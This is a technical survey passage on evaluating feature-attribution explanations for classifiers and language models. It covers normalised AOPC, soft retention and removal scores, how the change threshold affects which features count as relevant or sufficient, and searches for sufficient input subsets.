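The highest reachable AOPC differs just as much between trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but mediocre for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues, and suggest that conclusions from such comparisons may need re-evaluation. They think the problem arises even between two copies of one architecture that differ only in their random starting weights.

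### Normalised AOPC

Their remedy is to rescale each score by the range that the model allows on that input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's printed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but the accompanying algorithm has the right form. The correct attributions for both linear models now score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency, the best possible values.

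An older normalisation, which takes much less computation, appears in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023). It divides each drop by the drop from zeroing the whole input, which takes one extra run of the model. This corrects for differences in overall confidence, but it can't solve the problem that Edin and colleagues describe. Zeroing the whole input lowers the output by exactly 1 in all four toy models, so dividing by that drop would leave every number in the table unchanged.

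To see how much normalisation matters, Edin and colleagues applied eight attribution methods to twelve language models and ranked the results before and after normalising. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. "Comp." and "suff." stand for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comp. | Ranking of models, suff. | Ranking of methods, comp. | Ranking of methods, suff. |
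|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed comparisons between models substantially, but it had little effect on comparisons between attribution methods on the same model. On a single input, the same limits apply to every attribution method, so rescaling can't change the methods' order. The order can change only when researchers average over inputs with different ranges. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalisation is unnecessary for comparing methods on one model and one dataset. That seems reasonable for most of these datasets, though a correlation of 0.81 on SNLI means that some pairs of methods changed order.

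Normalisation had a larger effect on short texts. Edin and colleagues guess that models use only a few words of a long text. Once a good ranking has removed those words, every later step shows the full drop, so the best comprehensiveness approaches the same value for all models and normalisation has less to correct.

Large gaps between models can also remain after the correction. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. All eight methods did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that it combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, but they did not test this.

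The main drawback is the computation needed to find the limits. Ordinary AOPC needs N runs of the model for an input with N features. The exact version of Edin and colleagues tries all N! removal orders, so they used it only on texts of up to 12 features, since 12 features can be removed in 479 million orders. However, 2^N runs are enough to find the best and worst orders, because the output after a removal depends on which features are missing and not on the order of removal. That is 4,096 runs for 12 features, but it is still infeasible for a text of 100 words.

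For longer texts they use beam search, which builds removal orders one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B·N² runs. With B = 5 and BERT on an A100 graphics processor, an example with 100 features took around a minute, and one with 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The same limits can then be used for every attribution method tested on that model. Models trained on the news dataset AG-News needed B = 1,000 before the limits stabilised, perhaps because some words have an effect only when they are removed together, and a narrow search discards the order that removes one before it tries removing the other. The limits are only the best that the search found, so if an attribution's order goes beyond them, its normalised score falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

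### Soft scores

All the scores so far use only the ranking of the features, not the sizes of their attribution scores. Zhao and Aletras proposed soft scores to take the sizes into account. A language model represents each word or word fragment (a token) as a vector of numbers. Their retention test keeps each number in a token's vector with a probability equal to the token's attribution score, and otherwise sets it to zero. Their removal test keeps each number with a probability of one minus the score. Zhao and Aletras also hoped that a text with partly erased tokens would be less unfamiliar to the model than one with whole words missing.

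To check whether soft scores are better, they counted how often each score rated a real attribution above random numbers for the same text. Averaged over five attribution methods and four datasets, the soft version raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, so even the soft scores are close to chance. Ties may partly explain the low shares, because the scores treat any rise in the output as no change, and two explanations can then get the same value. The check also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which is part of what the scores are meant to establish.

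In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) extended soft scores to models that generate text. They used the scores to argue that their attribution method, also called ReAGent, is more faithful than seven common alternatives. These models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Zhao and Shan found the probability of any single token too erratic to use.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, therefore compare whole distributions. Let D be the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an alteration, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Let D₀ be the distance when every token's vector is zero. The two soft scores are then:

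soft retention score = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀, with tokens kept according to their scores

soft removal score = D / D₀, with tokens removed according to their scores

Higher is better for both. In this version each token's vector is either kept whole or zeroed whole.

### The bias and its correction

With soft scores, a method whose attribution scores are higher on average keeps more of the text in the retention test, because the expected number of words kept is the sum of those scores. Top-k scores avoid this flaw. Huang and Chan measured the effect for the language model Llama on IMDb film reviews. Value Zeroing, a method that zeroes one token at a time, kept 8 words on average and had the lowest soft retention score, 0.032. Gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and scored 0.086 to 0.089. Random attribution scores kept 80 words and scored 0.132, higher than every method except Huang and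 Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and scored 0.138.

Huang and Chan attribute the results of both soft scores to this bias, but their figures support that explanation more clearly for retention. Random numbers also erase the most words in the removal test, yet they scored 0.005, no better than the gradient-based methods.

The correction fixes the expected share of words in advance. It raises every attribution score s_i to a power α, chosen so that the average over the m words equals a target π:

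(1/m) · Σ s_i^α = π

If every score is strictly between 0 and 1, increasing α makes them all smaller, and their average falls steadily from 1 at α = 0 towards 0. Exactly one α therefore fits each target average, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. The order of the words by score stays the same.

Take a text of four words and two attribution methods, A and B:

| Word | Method A | Method B | Method B with α = ½ |
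|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| acting | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| plot | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| drags | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Expected number of words kept | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Both methods rank the words identically, so they get the same top-k scores. The uncorrected soft retention test keeps 2.0 words for A but only 1.3 for B. With a target of π = 0.5, A's scores already have the right average, so α = 1. B's scores must sum to 2, which they do with α = ½, since √0.81 + √0.36 + √0.09 + √0.04 = 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2. The correction therefore makes the two methods indistinguishable.

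That is the right result if the sizes of B's scores are just a matter of scale, but it also discards any real information in them. Differences in the shape of the list remain. A third method with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 needs α ≈ 0.46 for the same target and ends up with about 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35, which still differs from A. Scores of exactly 0 also stay at 0 for any positive α. If 60 percent of the words have a score of 0, no positive α can bring the average above 0.4.

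### Results on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan computed the corrected scores for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve. They averaged 15 random draws for each input and target. They ran the tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets that cover sentiment, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing. The table shows averages over the datasets, and higher values are better in every column.

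| Method | Retention, Llama | Retention, Mistral | Removal, Llama | Removal, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Gradient-Input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
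| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Random numbers | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

No method is clearly best on retention. The top seven are within 0.02 of one another on each model, and only Gradient-Input is among the best three on both. Grad-ELLM, which led on the film reviews before the correction, comes seventh on both models. ReAGent beats only random numbers, although Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save time.

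Grad-ELLM, which combines the model's attention with its gradients, has the best average removal score for both models, but its lead is less secure than it looks. On Llama, the lead comes from the yes-or-no questions, where the removal scores range from 1.6 to 2.4. A score above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than zeroing all of it, which makes D₀ a questionable reference value there. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), attention weights (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). On Mistral, it leads by 0.003. Huang and Chan also used these same scores to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

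On removal, random numbers score better on average than three of the eight methods on Llama and two on Mistral. Huang and Chan observe that attribution methods tend to beat random numbers only at targets above one half. They leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods rank the wrong words highest.

They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three classification datasets, removing or restoring 5 percent of the tokens at a time and recording how often the predicted class changed. Value Zeroing did best at deletion on Llama, and attention weights did best at deletion on Mistral, while DeepLIFT and Saliency did best at insertion. Grad-ELLM did reasonably well at deletion but worse than most methods at insertion. Huang and Chan attribute this to Grad-ELLM spreading its scores over many words, so that a little noise can change the order of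 the scores, which is the only thing these tests depend on.

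## How the change threshold decides which features count

Calling a feature relevant or a set of features sufficient requires a change threshold ε, and the effect of choosing a different ε is hard to predict. For example, a stricter threshold doesn't necessarily make more features relevant.

### Same number or same class

The numerical test lets the output for an altered input x′ differ from f(x) by up to ε, while the class test checks only whether a classifier's predicted class stays the same.

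Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when its probability is at least 0.5, and removing a feature lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.55. The class test registers no change because the output is still "yes", even though the probability fell by 0.40. On another input, removing a feature lowers the probability from 0.52 to 0.48. The class test registers a change, although the probability fell by only 0.04. With ε = 0.1, the numerical test registers a change in the first case but not the second.

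With two classes, the class test sets a different threshold for each input. The probability of the predicted class can fall by 0.45 if it starts at 0.95, but by only 0.02 if it starts at 0.52. A rise never changes the predicted class. Confident predictions therefore tend to have smaller sufficient sets than borderline ones, even if the model combines the features in the same way for both, so differences in set size across inputs partly reflect differences in confidence.

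### The similarity predicate

Logic-based explanation methods use a model's exact definition to prove what its output will be over a whole range of inputs. Past work of this kind concentrated on classifiers and the class test. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, extends the approach to regression models, which output a number such as a price. The extension rests on a similarity predicate σ, a function that is true when an altered input's output counts as the same:

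regression: σ(x′) is true if |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

classification: σ(x′) is true if x′ and x get the same class

The other definitions use only σ, so they work for both kinds of model. A set S is a guaranteed sufficient set if σ(x′) is true for every x′ that agrees with x on S. It is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is a guaranteed sufficient set. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal set.

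An example from Marques-Silva shows that a feature's relevance can depend on the exact threshold. A small regression tree has three features and outputs ½ whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 0 if x₃ is 0 or 2, and either 2.25 or 4.5 if x₃ is 1. The input is (1, 1, 2), which gives an output of ½, and the threshold is also ½. Fixing x₃ = 2 keeps the output at either 0 or ½, and the definition counts a difference of exactly ½ as no change. Both {1} and {3} are therefore subset-minimal sets, and feature 3 is relevant. Marques-Silva concludes instead that {1} is the only such set and that feature 3 is irrelevant, which would be correct for any threshold below ½, or if the definition used < in place of ≤.

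The threshold also matters in a dispute over Shapley values. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a model with two 0/1 features that outputs 1.5 at (0,1), −0.5 at (0,0), and 1 whenever x₁ = 1. At the input (1,1), fixing x₁ guarantees the output, so only feature 1 is relevant when ε = 0. Yet the Shapley scores are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2, which Létoffé and colleagues consider misleading.

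At ε = 0.5, fixing x₂ = 1 now guarantees a similar output (1 or 1.5), so feature 2 is relevant too and its score no longer looks odd. Feature 1's score of zero remains hard to defend until ε reaches 1.5, when even the empty set is sufficient. But raising the threshold doesn't answer the objection. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a version of the model with a parameter that stretches its outputs, and for any fixed threshold, some value of that parameter makes feature 2 irrelevant again.

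A yes-or-no predicate also treats all insufficient sets alike. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, object to this and propose scores that count the counterexamples a feature rules out. In their three-feature example, no single feature is sufficient. But fixing only feature 2 leaves 9 possible completions, 4 of which change the class, while fixing only feature 3 leaves 6, of which 1 does.

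### One model at eight thresholds

The model f = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, where each feature is 0 or 1, outputs 7 at the input (1,1,1). When a set S is kept, every other feature may be 0 or 1, and setting one to 0 lowers the output by its weight. The output changes most when all the features outside S are 0, so S is a guaranteed sufficient set exactly when their weights add up to at most the threshold ε.

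| ε | Subset-minimal sufficient sets | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {1,2,3} | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | {1,2} | 1, 2 |
| 2 | {1,2} and {1,3} | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | {1} | 1 |
| 4 | {1} and {2,3} | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | {1} and {2} | 1, 2 |
| 6 | {1}, {2} and {3} | 1, 2, 3 |
| 7 | the empty set | none |

The weights are whole numbers, so a threshold between two rows gives the same result as the lower one.

Feature 3 is relevant at ε = 0, 2, 4 and 6 and irrelevant at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 7. Feature 2 becomes irrelevant at ε = 3 and relevant again at ε = 4. The model is the same in every row. As ε rises, a sufficient set stays sufficient but can stop being minimal. For example, {1,3} becomes sufficient at ε = 2, when it is one of the two smallest sufficient sets. At ε = 3, feature 1 is sufficient alone, so feature 3 is superfluous in {1,3}. At ε = 4, {2,3} becomes sufficient, so feature 3 is relevant again.

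In general, a set in this model becomes subset-minimal when ε reaches the sum of the weights outside it, and stays so until ε has risen further by the smallest weight inside it. Sets containing a feature with a small weight are therefore minimal only over short ranges of ε, which is why feature 3 switches between relevant and irrelevant most often. With ten features weighted 1, 2, 4, ..., 512, the feature with the smallest weight is relevant at every even threshold from 0 to 1,022 and irrelevant at every odd one.

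Two other summaries of the same table change in only one direction as ε rises. The size of the smallest sufficient set never increases, and here it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. A feature belongs to *every* sufficient set exactly when its weight is greater than ε, so a feature that loses this status never regains it. Feature 3 loses it at ε = 1, feature 2 at ε = 2 and feature 1 at ε = 4.

Researchers who study voting know this kind of behaviour well. In a weighted vote, each party has a weight, such as its number of seats, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. In the example, the kept features act as a coalition, and the quota is 7 − ε. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (Oren, Filmus and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 50 seats each and a third has 20. With a simple majority as the quota, all three have equal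 power, because any two can pass a bill and none can pass one alone.

The Shapley value measures a party's power, here as the share of joining orders in which that party brings the coalition up to the quota. In the 4-2-1 model, feature 2's share is 1/3, 1/2, 1/6, 0, 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 as ε goes from 0 to 6 in steps of 1. So averaging over orders doesn't remove the fluctuation if what is averaged is a yes-or-no verdict.

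Weights of 4, 2 and 1 make the pattern tidy but don't cause it. In *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016), Oren and colleagues note that for arbitrary weights, tiny changes in the quota can sharply alter the voters' Shapley values. They found a milder effect when weights are random but nearly equal. Voters then have nearly equal power at most quotas, but at some the strongest voter can have about twice as much power as the weakest. They also mention proposals to correct imbalances of power in the EU's Council by changing the quota, which is easier to agree on than new weights. Similarly, a developer who wants feature 3 to be irrelevant can set the threshold ε to 1, 3 or 5, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

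### When sufficient and necessary sets must overlap

The guarantees above cover every value of the removed features. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* uses averages instead. Let f(x_S) be the restricted prediction when only S is kept, and let f(x_∅) be the baseline output, when nothing is kept. Then, measuring distance by the absolute difference:

S is ε-sufficient if |f(x) − f(x_S)| ≤ ε

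S is ε-necessary if |f(x_rest) − f(x_∅)| ≤ ε, where "rest" means all the features outside S

A larger ε makes both conditions easier to meet. Once ε is as large as the gap between f(x) and f(x_∅), even the empty set meets both, so a threshold is hard to interpret without comparing it with that gap.

If ε is smaller than half the gap, an ε-sufficient set and an ε-necessary set must share at least one feature, provided that every superset of the sufficient set is also ε-sufficient or every superset of the necessary set is also ε-necessary.

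The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a sufficient set S and a necessary set N share no features, and every superset of S is ε-sufficient.

1. All of S lies outside N, so the features outside N form a superset of S. Keeping them gives an output within ε of f(x).
2. Because N is ε-necessary, keeping those same features gives an output within ε of f(x_∅).
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance from f(x) to f(x_∅) is at most the sum of the two distances, or 2ε.

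But if ε is less than half the gap, 2ε is less than the gap, which is a contradiction. If the extra condition holds for N instead, the same argument works with the output for S alone as the midpoint.

The 4-2-1 model shows what happens above the limit. Suppose each removed feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The baseline output is 3.5, so the gap is 3.5 and half of it is 1.75. Because the model adds up its features, both distances equal half the weight outside S, so the same sets pass both tests. Any set without feature 1 has a distance of at least 2. Every passing set therefore contains feature 1 when ε is below 1.75, so all passing sets overlap. At ε = 2, {1} and {2,3} each pass both tests but share no features.

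The condition on supersets is also needed. Suppose a model has three 0/1 features, removed features are set to 0, and the original input is (1,1,1). The model outputs 1 at (1,1,1), 0 at (1,0,1), 1 at (1,0,0) and 0 at (0,0,0). Keeping only feature 1 preserves the output, and removing only feature 2 brings it to the baseline. So {1} is sufficient and {2} is necessary even at ε = 0, although the two sets don't overlap. The condition fails because adding feature 3 to {1} makes it insufficient. Image classifiers can behave like this, as in the example of the ladybug whose label changed to newt. Guaranteed sufficient sets always satisfy the condition, because fixing more features only narrows the range of possible inputs.

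### Weighing sufficiency against necessity

A set can be sufficient without being necessary, so *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes searching for a small set that is reasonably good at both. The search limits the number of features and minimises

λ · |f(x) − f(x_S)| + (1 − λ) · |f(x_rest) − f(x_∅)|

where the weight λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only sufficiency counts, and at λ = 0 only necessity does. If the best set has a total of e, it is sufficient at a threshold of e/λ and necessary at a threshold of e/(1 − λ), because neither term can exceed the total. With e = 0.05 and equal weights, both thresholds are 0.1. With λ = 0.9, the set is sufficient at about 0.06, but the guarantee for necessity is only 0.5, which is almost worthless for a probability. Choosing λ is therefore also a way of choosing two thresholds.

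One experiment used brain scans and a convolutional network trained to detect bleeding. For 20 scans in which the network had detected a bleed, an optimisation procedure found sets of pixels for λ = 1, λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, replacing the removed pixels with those of the average training image. In the scans shown, the sufficient sets covered one or two of the bleeds but never all. In a patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set covered only the left side. The necessary sets included at least part of every bleed, and the equal-weight sets (λ = 0.5) were nearly identical to them. The bleeds are redundant, like the features of the "or" model.

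In this experiment, masking the necessary set lowered the network's output to about 0.64, which is also its output for the average image. The gap can therefore be at most 0.36, so the overlap result applies only for thresholds below 0.18. If the network's cut-off for reporting a bleed is 0.5, these sets would count as unnecessary under the class test, because masking them leaves the answer at "bleed".

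The same experiment tested four existing attribution methods, including integrated gradients. Many found sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones. The comparison favours the new sets because the procedure optimised them for the same two quantities that the experiment used to compare the methods.

### Keeping the class but losing the confidence

Under the class test, a guaranteed sufficient set fixes the predicted class but not its probability. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) illustrates this with two irises that a model classifies as *setosa*. The probability of another species is 0.02 for one flower and 0.49 for the other. Both have a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.2, and those two values are enough to guarantee the class, so the same explanation applies to both predictions.

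One proposal is to give each set of kept features a minimum confidence threshold, which is the lowest confidence score the model gives to any input that shares the kept values. The user doesn't choose this threshold but can set a floor and ask for a subset-minimal set whose threshold is at least that high. The ordinary class guarantee is the special case in which the floor is the boundary between the classes. No set can guarantee more confidence than the original prediction has, because every set also covers the original input.

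Chagas and colleagues work out the details for boosted trees. Such a model consists of many small decision trees, each of which outputs a number. The numbers add up to a score s, whose sign determines the class, and 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. To find the minimum confidence of a set, they proceed as follows:

1. They write each path through each tree as a rule: if these conditions hold, this tree outputs this number.
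2. They fix the kept features at their original values and leave the others free.
3. A solver finds the lowest total score that the rules allow if the predicted class is the positive one, or the highest if it is the negative one.

Adding up each tree's worst output separately could give a total that no real input produces, because two trees may reach their worst outputs at different values of the same feature. The solver avoids this by giving each feature a single value across all the trees.

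In a two-tree example, the kept feature is a petal width of 1.9. The first tree can output −3 or −1, depending on petal length, and the second always outputs −2, so the total is −5 or −3. The total closer to the boundary at 0 is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for *setosa*. Keeping this feature fixed therefore guarantees the class with at least that much confidence.

The experiments covered four public datasets, with 100 inputs from each class. The floors were 25, 50 and 75 percent of the original score, not of the probability. For example, a prediction with probability 0.98 has a score of about 3.9, and half of that score corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. The table gives averages for inputs in the positive class. Each cell shows the guaranteed probability, followed by the number of features in the set.

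| Dataset (features) | Original probability | Class only | 25% floor | 50% floor | 75% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 / 3.5 | 0.70 / 4.0 | 0.77 / 4.4 | 0.81 / 5.3 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 / 4.9 | 0.71 / 5.1 | 0.79 / 5.6 | 0.84 / 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 / 3.3 | 0.91 / 4.7 | 0.97 / 6.0 | 0.99 / 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 / 13.3 | 0.71 / 15.2 | 0.83 / 17.5 | 0.89 / 19.1 |

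With the class test alone, the guarantee is weak everywhere. On Spambase, a dataset of emails, the model's average confidence is 92 percent, but the explanations guarantee only 52 percent.

Chagas and colleagues describe the added length as modest because they divide it by the number of features in the dataset. On Spambase, the 75 percent floor adds 5.9 features out of 57, or about 10 percent. A reader would instead compare the explanation with the shorter one, and it is 44 percent longer on Spambase and more than twice as long on Mushroom. The lowest floor improves the guarantee most per added feature. It raises the guarantee from 0.62 to 0.91 on Mushroom by adding about 1.4 features, and from 0.58 to 0.71 on Adult by adding 0.2.

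A higher floor can also remove features from an explanation. One person in the Adult census data had a predicted probability of 0.98. The class-only set contained occupation, age, capital gain, education and relationship status, and it guaranteed a probability of at least 0.51. With a floor at half the score, the new set had six features and guaranteed at least 0.89. It dropped occupation and age and added capital loss, working hours and marital status. Features can therefore enter and leave explanations of trained models, as in the 4-2-1 example, although a different order of removal might have kept occupation.

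Class-only sets are weak partly because the search doesn't always return the subset-minimal set with the best guarantee. For 1 to 34 percent of inputs, depending on the dataset and class, Chagas and colleagues found a set of the same size with a better guarantee.

Unlike the test |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε, a floor ignores rises in the output. For the washbasin photograph from the first section, Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was both sufficient and necessary for the class. The model labelled this set with confidence 0.757, against 0.6 for the whole picture, so a floor accepts it but the two-sided test at ε = 0.1 rejects it. Matching the original confidence took 82 percent of the image. The added pixels lowered the confidence, even though the model labelled them "washbasin" on their own. A threshold of zero on a continuous output can therefore require most of an input without showing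 that the model's answer depends on most of it.

### Choosing a threshold

The best justification for a threshold is a decision that depends on it. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, study linear classifiers that may decline to answer. The classifier answers "positive" if its score is above an upper cut-off, "negative" if it is below a lower one, and passes the case to a person if the score is in between. The cut-offs are the values that minimise

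error rate + w · rejection rate

where w is the cost of handing over a case relative to the cost of a mistake. For a positive answer, a sufficient set has to keep the score above the upper cut-off for all values of the other features. The largest tolerable drop is then the distance from the score to the cut-off, and it follows from the costs.

In the 4-2-1 model, an upper cut-off of 4.5 would make {1,2} and {1,3} the subset-minimal sets, because they guarantee scores of at least 6 and 5, while feature 1 alone guarantees only 4. If human review became cheaper, the classifier could reject more cases, for example with a cut-off of 5.5, which would leave only {1,2}. Rejected cases are harder to explain because their scores have to stay between two limits, and Fernandes and Rocha found that explanations for these cases tend to be larger.

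This justification applies only when the question is about the decision itself, as when an applicant asks why a model approved a loan. It doesn't suit an engineer who wants to know what moves the score within the approved range. For a regression model, the threshold might be based on the error that users already tolerate, such as a few thousand euros in a house valuation. Marques-Silva notes that the threshold of ½ in the regression tree keeps the explanations easy to compute, but convenience is a weaker reason, acceptable in a worked example but not in an audit.

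Often no decision determines the threshold, and then the results should cover a range of thresholds. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly argues that when features are selected from an attribution, any fixed cut between important and unimportant ones is somewhat arbitrary unless the scores fall into two clear groups. Averaging over several cuts suits graded scores, but averaging over thresholds in the 4-2-1 model would make feature 3 appear half relevant, hiding that it is relevant at some thresholds and not at others.

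A more informative report gives the smallest ε at which each set becomes sufficient. In the 4-2-1 model, that is 1 for {1,2}, 2 for {1,3}, 3 for {1}, 4 for {2,3}, 5 for {2} and 6 for {3}. The minimum confidence of Chagas and colleagues similarly measures how bad the worst case is, so readers can judge for themselves whether it is acceptable. With many features, listing every set is infeasible, but an experimenter can still report the smallest ε for each set that a search returns and repeat the search at several thresholds. In the 4-2-1 model, searching at only ε = 3 and ε = 4 would be enough to show that the threshold affects whether features 2 and 3 count as relevant.

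## Searching for a small set of features that is enough

A sentence of 20 words has more than a million possible sets of kept words, so testing them all to find the smallest sufficient one is rarely practical. Searches try only a small share of the sets, and their results depend on which sets they try as well as on the model.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, look for small sets of features that keep the model's output at or above a threshold τ with everything else masked. They call each one a sufficient input subset. The threshold is a confidence floor like those in the previous section, so it lets the output fall by up to f(x) − τ. To mask a feature, they replace it with its average value in the dataset. The search has three steps:

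1. Backward selection. Starting from the whole input, try masking each remaining feature in turn, and mask for good the one whose loss leaves the output highest. Repeat until every feature is gone, and record the order.
2. Rebuilding. Starting from a fully masked input, restore the features in reverse order until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the first set.
3. Repetition. Mask that set and repeat steps 1 and 2 on the other features, until those left over no longer reach τ together.

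Suppose a classifier gives the review "Superb acting, very funny" a 0.96 probability of being positive. The table below shows how step 1 might go, using invented numbers. Each cell gives the classifier's output after masking one more word.

| Words still present | Mask "superb" | Mask "acting" | Mask "very" | Mask "funny" | Word removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | very |
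| superb, acting, funny | 0.74 | 0.92 | – | 0.88 | acting |
| superb, funny | 0.70 | – | – | 0.80 | funny |
| superb | 0.50 | – | – | – | superb |

With τ = 0.75, step 2 restores "superb", gets 0.80 and stops, so the first set is {superb}. The other three words together still give 0.84, so the search continues with them. Suppose masking "acting" leaves 0.82, and masking "very" as well leaves 0.70. The second set is then {very, funny}, because "funny" alone falls below τ. If "acting" alone gives 0.54, the search ends because that is also below τ.

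| Threshold τ | Sets returned |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | none |
| 0.60 | {superb} and {funny} |
| 0.75 | {superb} and {very, funny} |
| 0.90 | {superb, funny} |
| 0.94 | {superb, acting, funny} |
| 0.96 | all four words |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 enlarges the first set and eliminates the second, because the three words other than "superb" together reach only 0.84. "Very" belongs to a set at 0.75, drops out at 0.90 and returns at 0.96, much as features came and went in the 4-2-1 model. At 0.50, the fully masked review already meets the threshold, so the search returns nothing.

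Step 1 continues after the output falls below τ because the output can recover later, as in the ladybug photograph, where a small set passed and a larger one failed. Working backward also helps when features interact. In the "and" model, starting from nothing and adding one feature at a time would show no gain from either feature alone.

Dropping any single feature from a returned set always takes the output below τ, because backward selection tried the least harmful removal and even that one went below the threshold. The set need not be subset-minimal, though. If extra features can lower the model's output, dropping two features at once might still leave a sufficient set. The returned set also need not be the smallest sufficient one. Suppose feature a alone gives 0.80, b and c give 0.95 together but little separately, and every other pair gives less than 0.95. At τ = 0.75, the search masks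 a first and returns {b, c}, even though {a} is smaller and also sufficient.

Carter and colleagues tried the search on networks that rate beers from written reviews. In one review it found three separate sets of words, each enough for a positive aroma rating at τ = 0.85. Equally long selections from LIME and integrated gradients often fell well short of the threshold, as expected, since only the new search is designed to meet it. More informatively, keeping only the sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma often failed to preserve the network's prediction.

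The best evidence that the sets can pick out real patterns comes from 422 networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The sets were closer to the known binding patterns than the other methods' selections were. Treating this as evidence assumes that the networks had learned those patterns, which is plausible given their accuracy.

### The overinterpretation study

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the search to image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet. The sets it found looked like scattered dots. The networks were convolutional designs from about 2014 to 2016, so the figures describe models of that time.

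On CIFAR-10, an average of 2.2 to 2.5 percent of the pixels was enough for 99 percent confidence, depending on the network. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1 percent of the pixels for 90 percent confidence. These averages cover only photographs that the networks classified with at least that much confidence when shown the whole image.

An ImageNet photograph has 89,401 pixels at Inception's input size, and the original search would need about 4 billion runs of the network to find one sufficient set. The team therefore used a faster version that ranks all the pixels by the gradient of the output and masks 100 at a time.

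For the next experiment, they kept only the pixels that backward selection had removed last, 5 percent of each image on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent on ImageNet. They tested the original networks on these pixels and trained new networks on them from scratch. For comparison, they trained other networks on pixels chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Network | Full images | Selected pixels, original network | Selected pixels, new network | Random pixels, new network |
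|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

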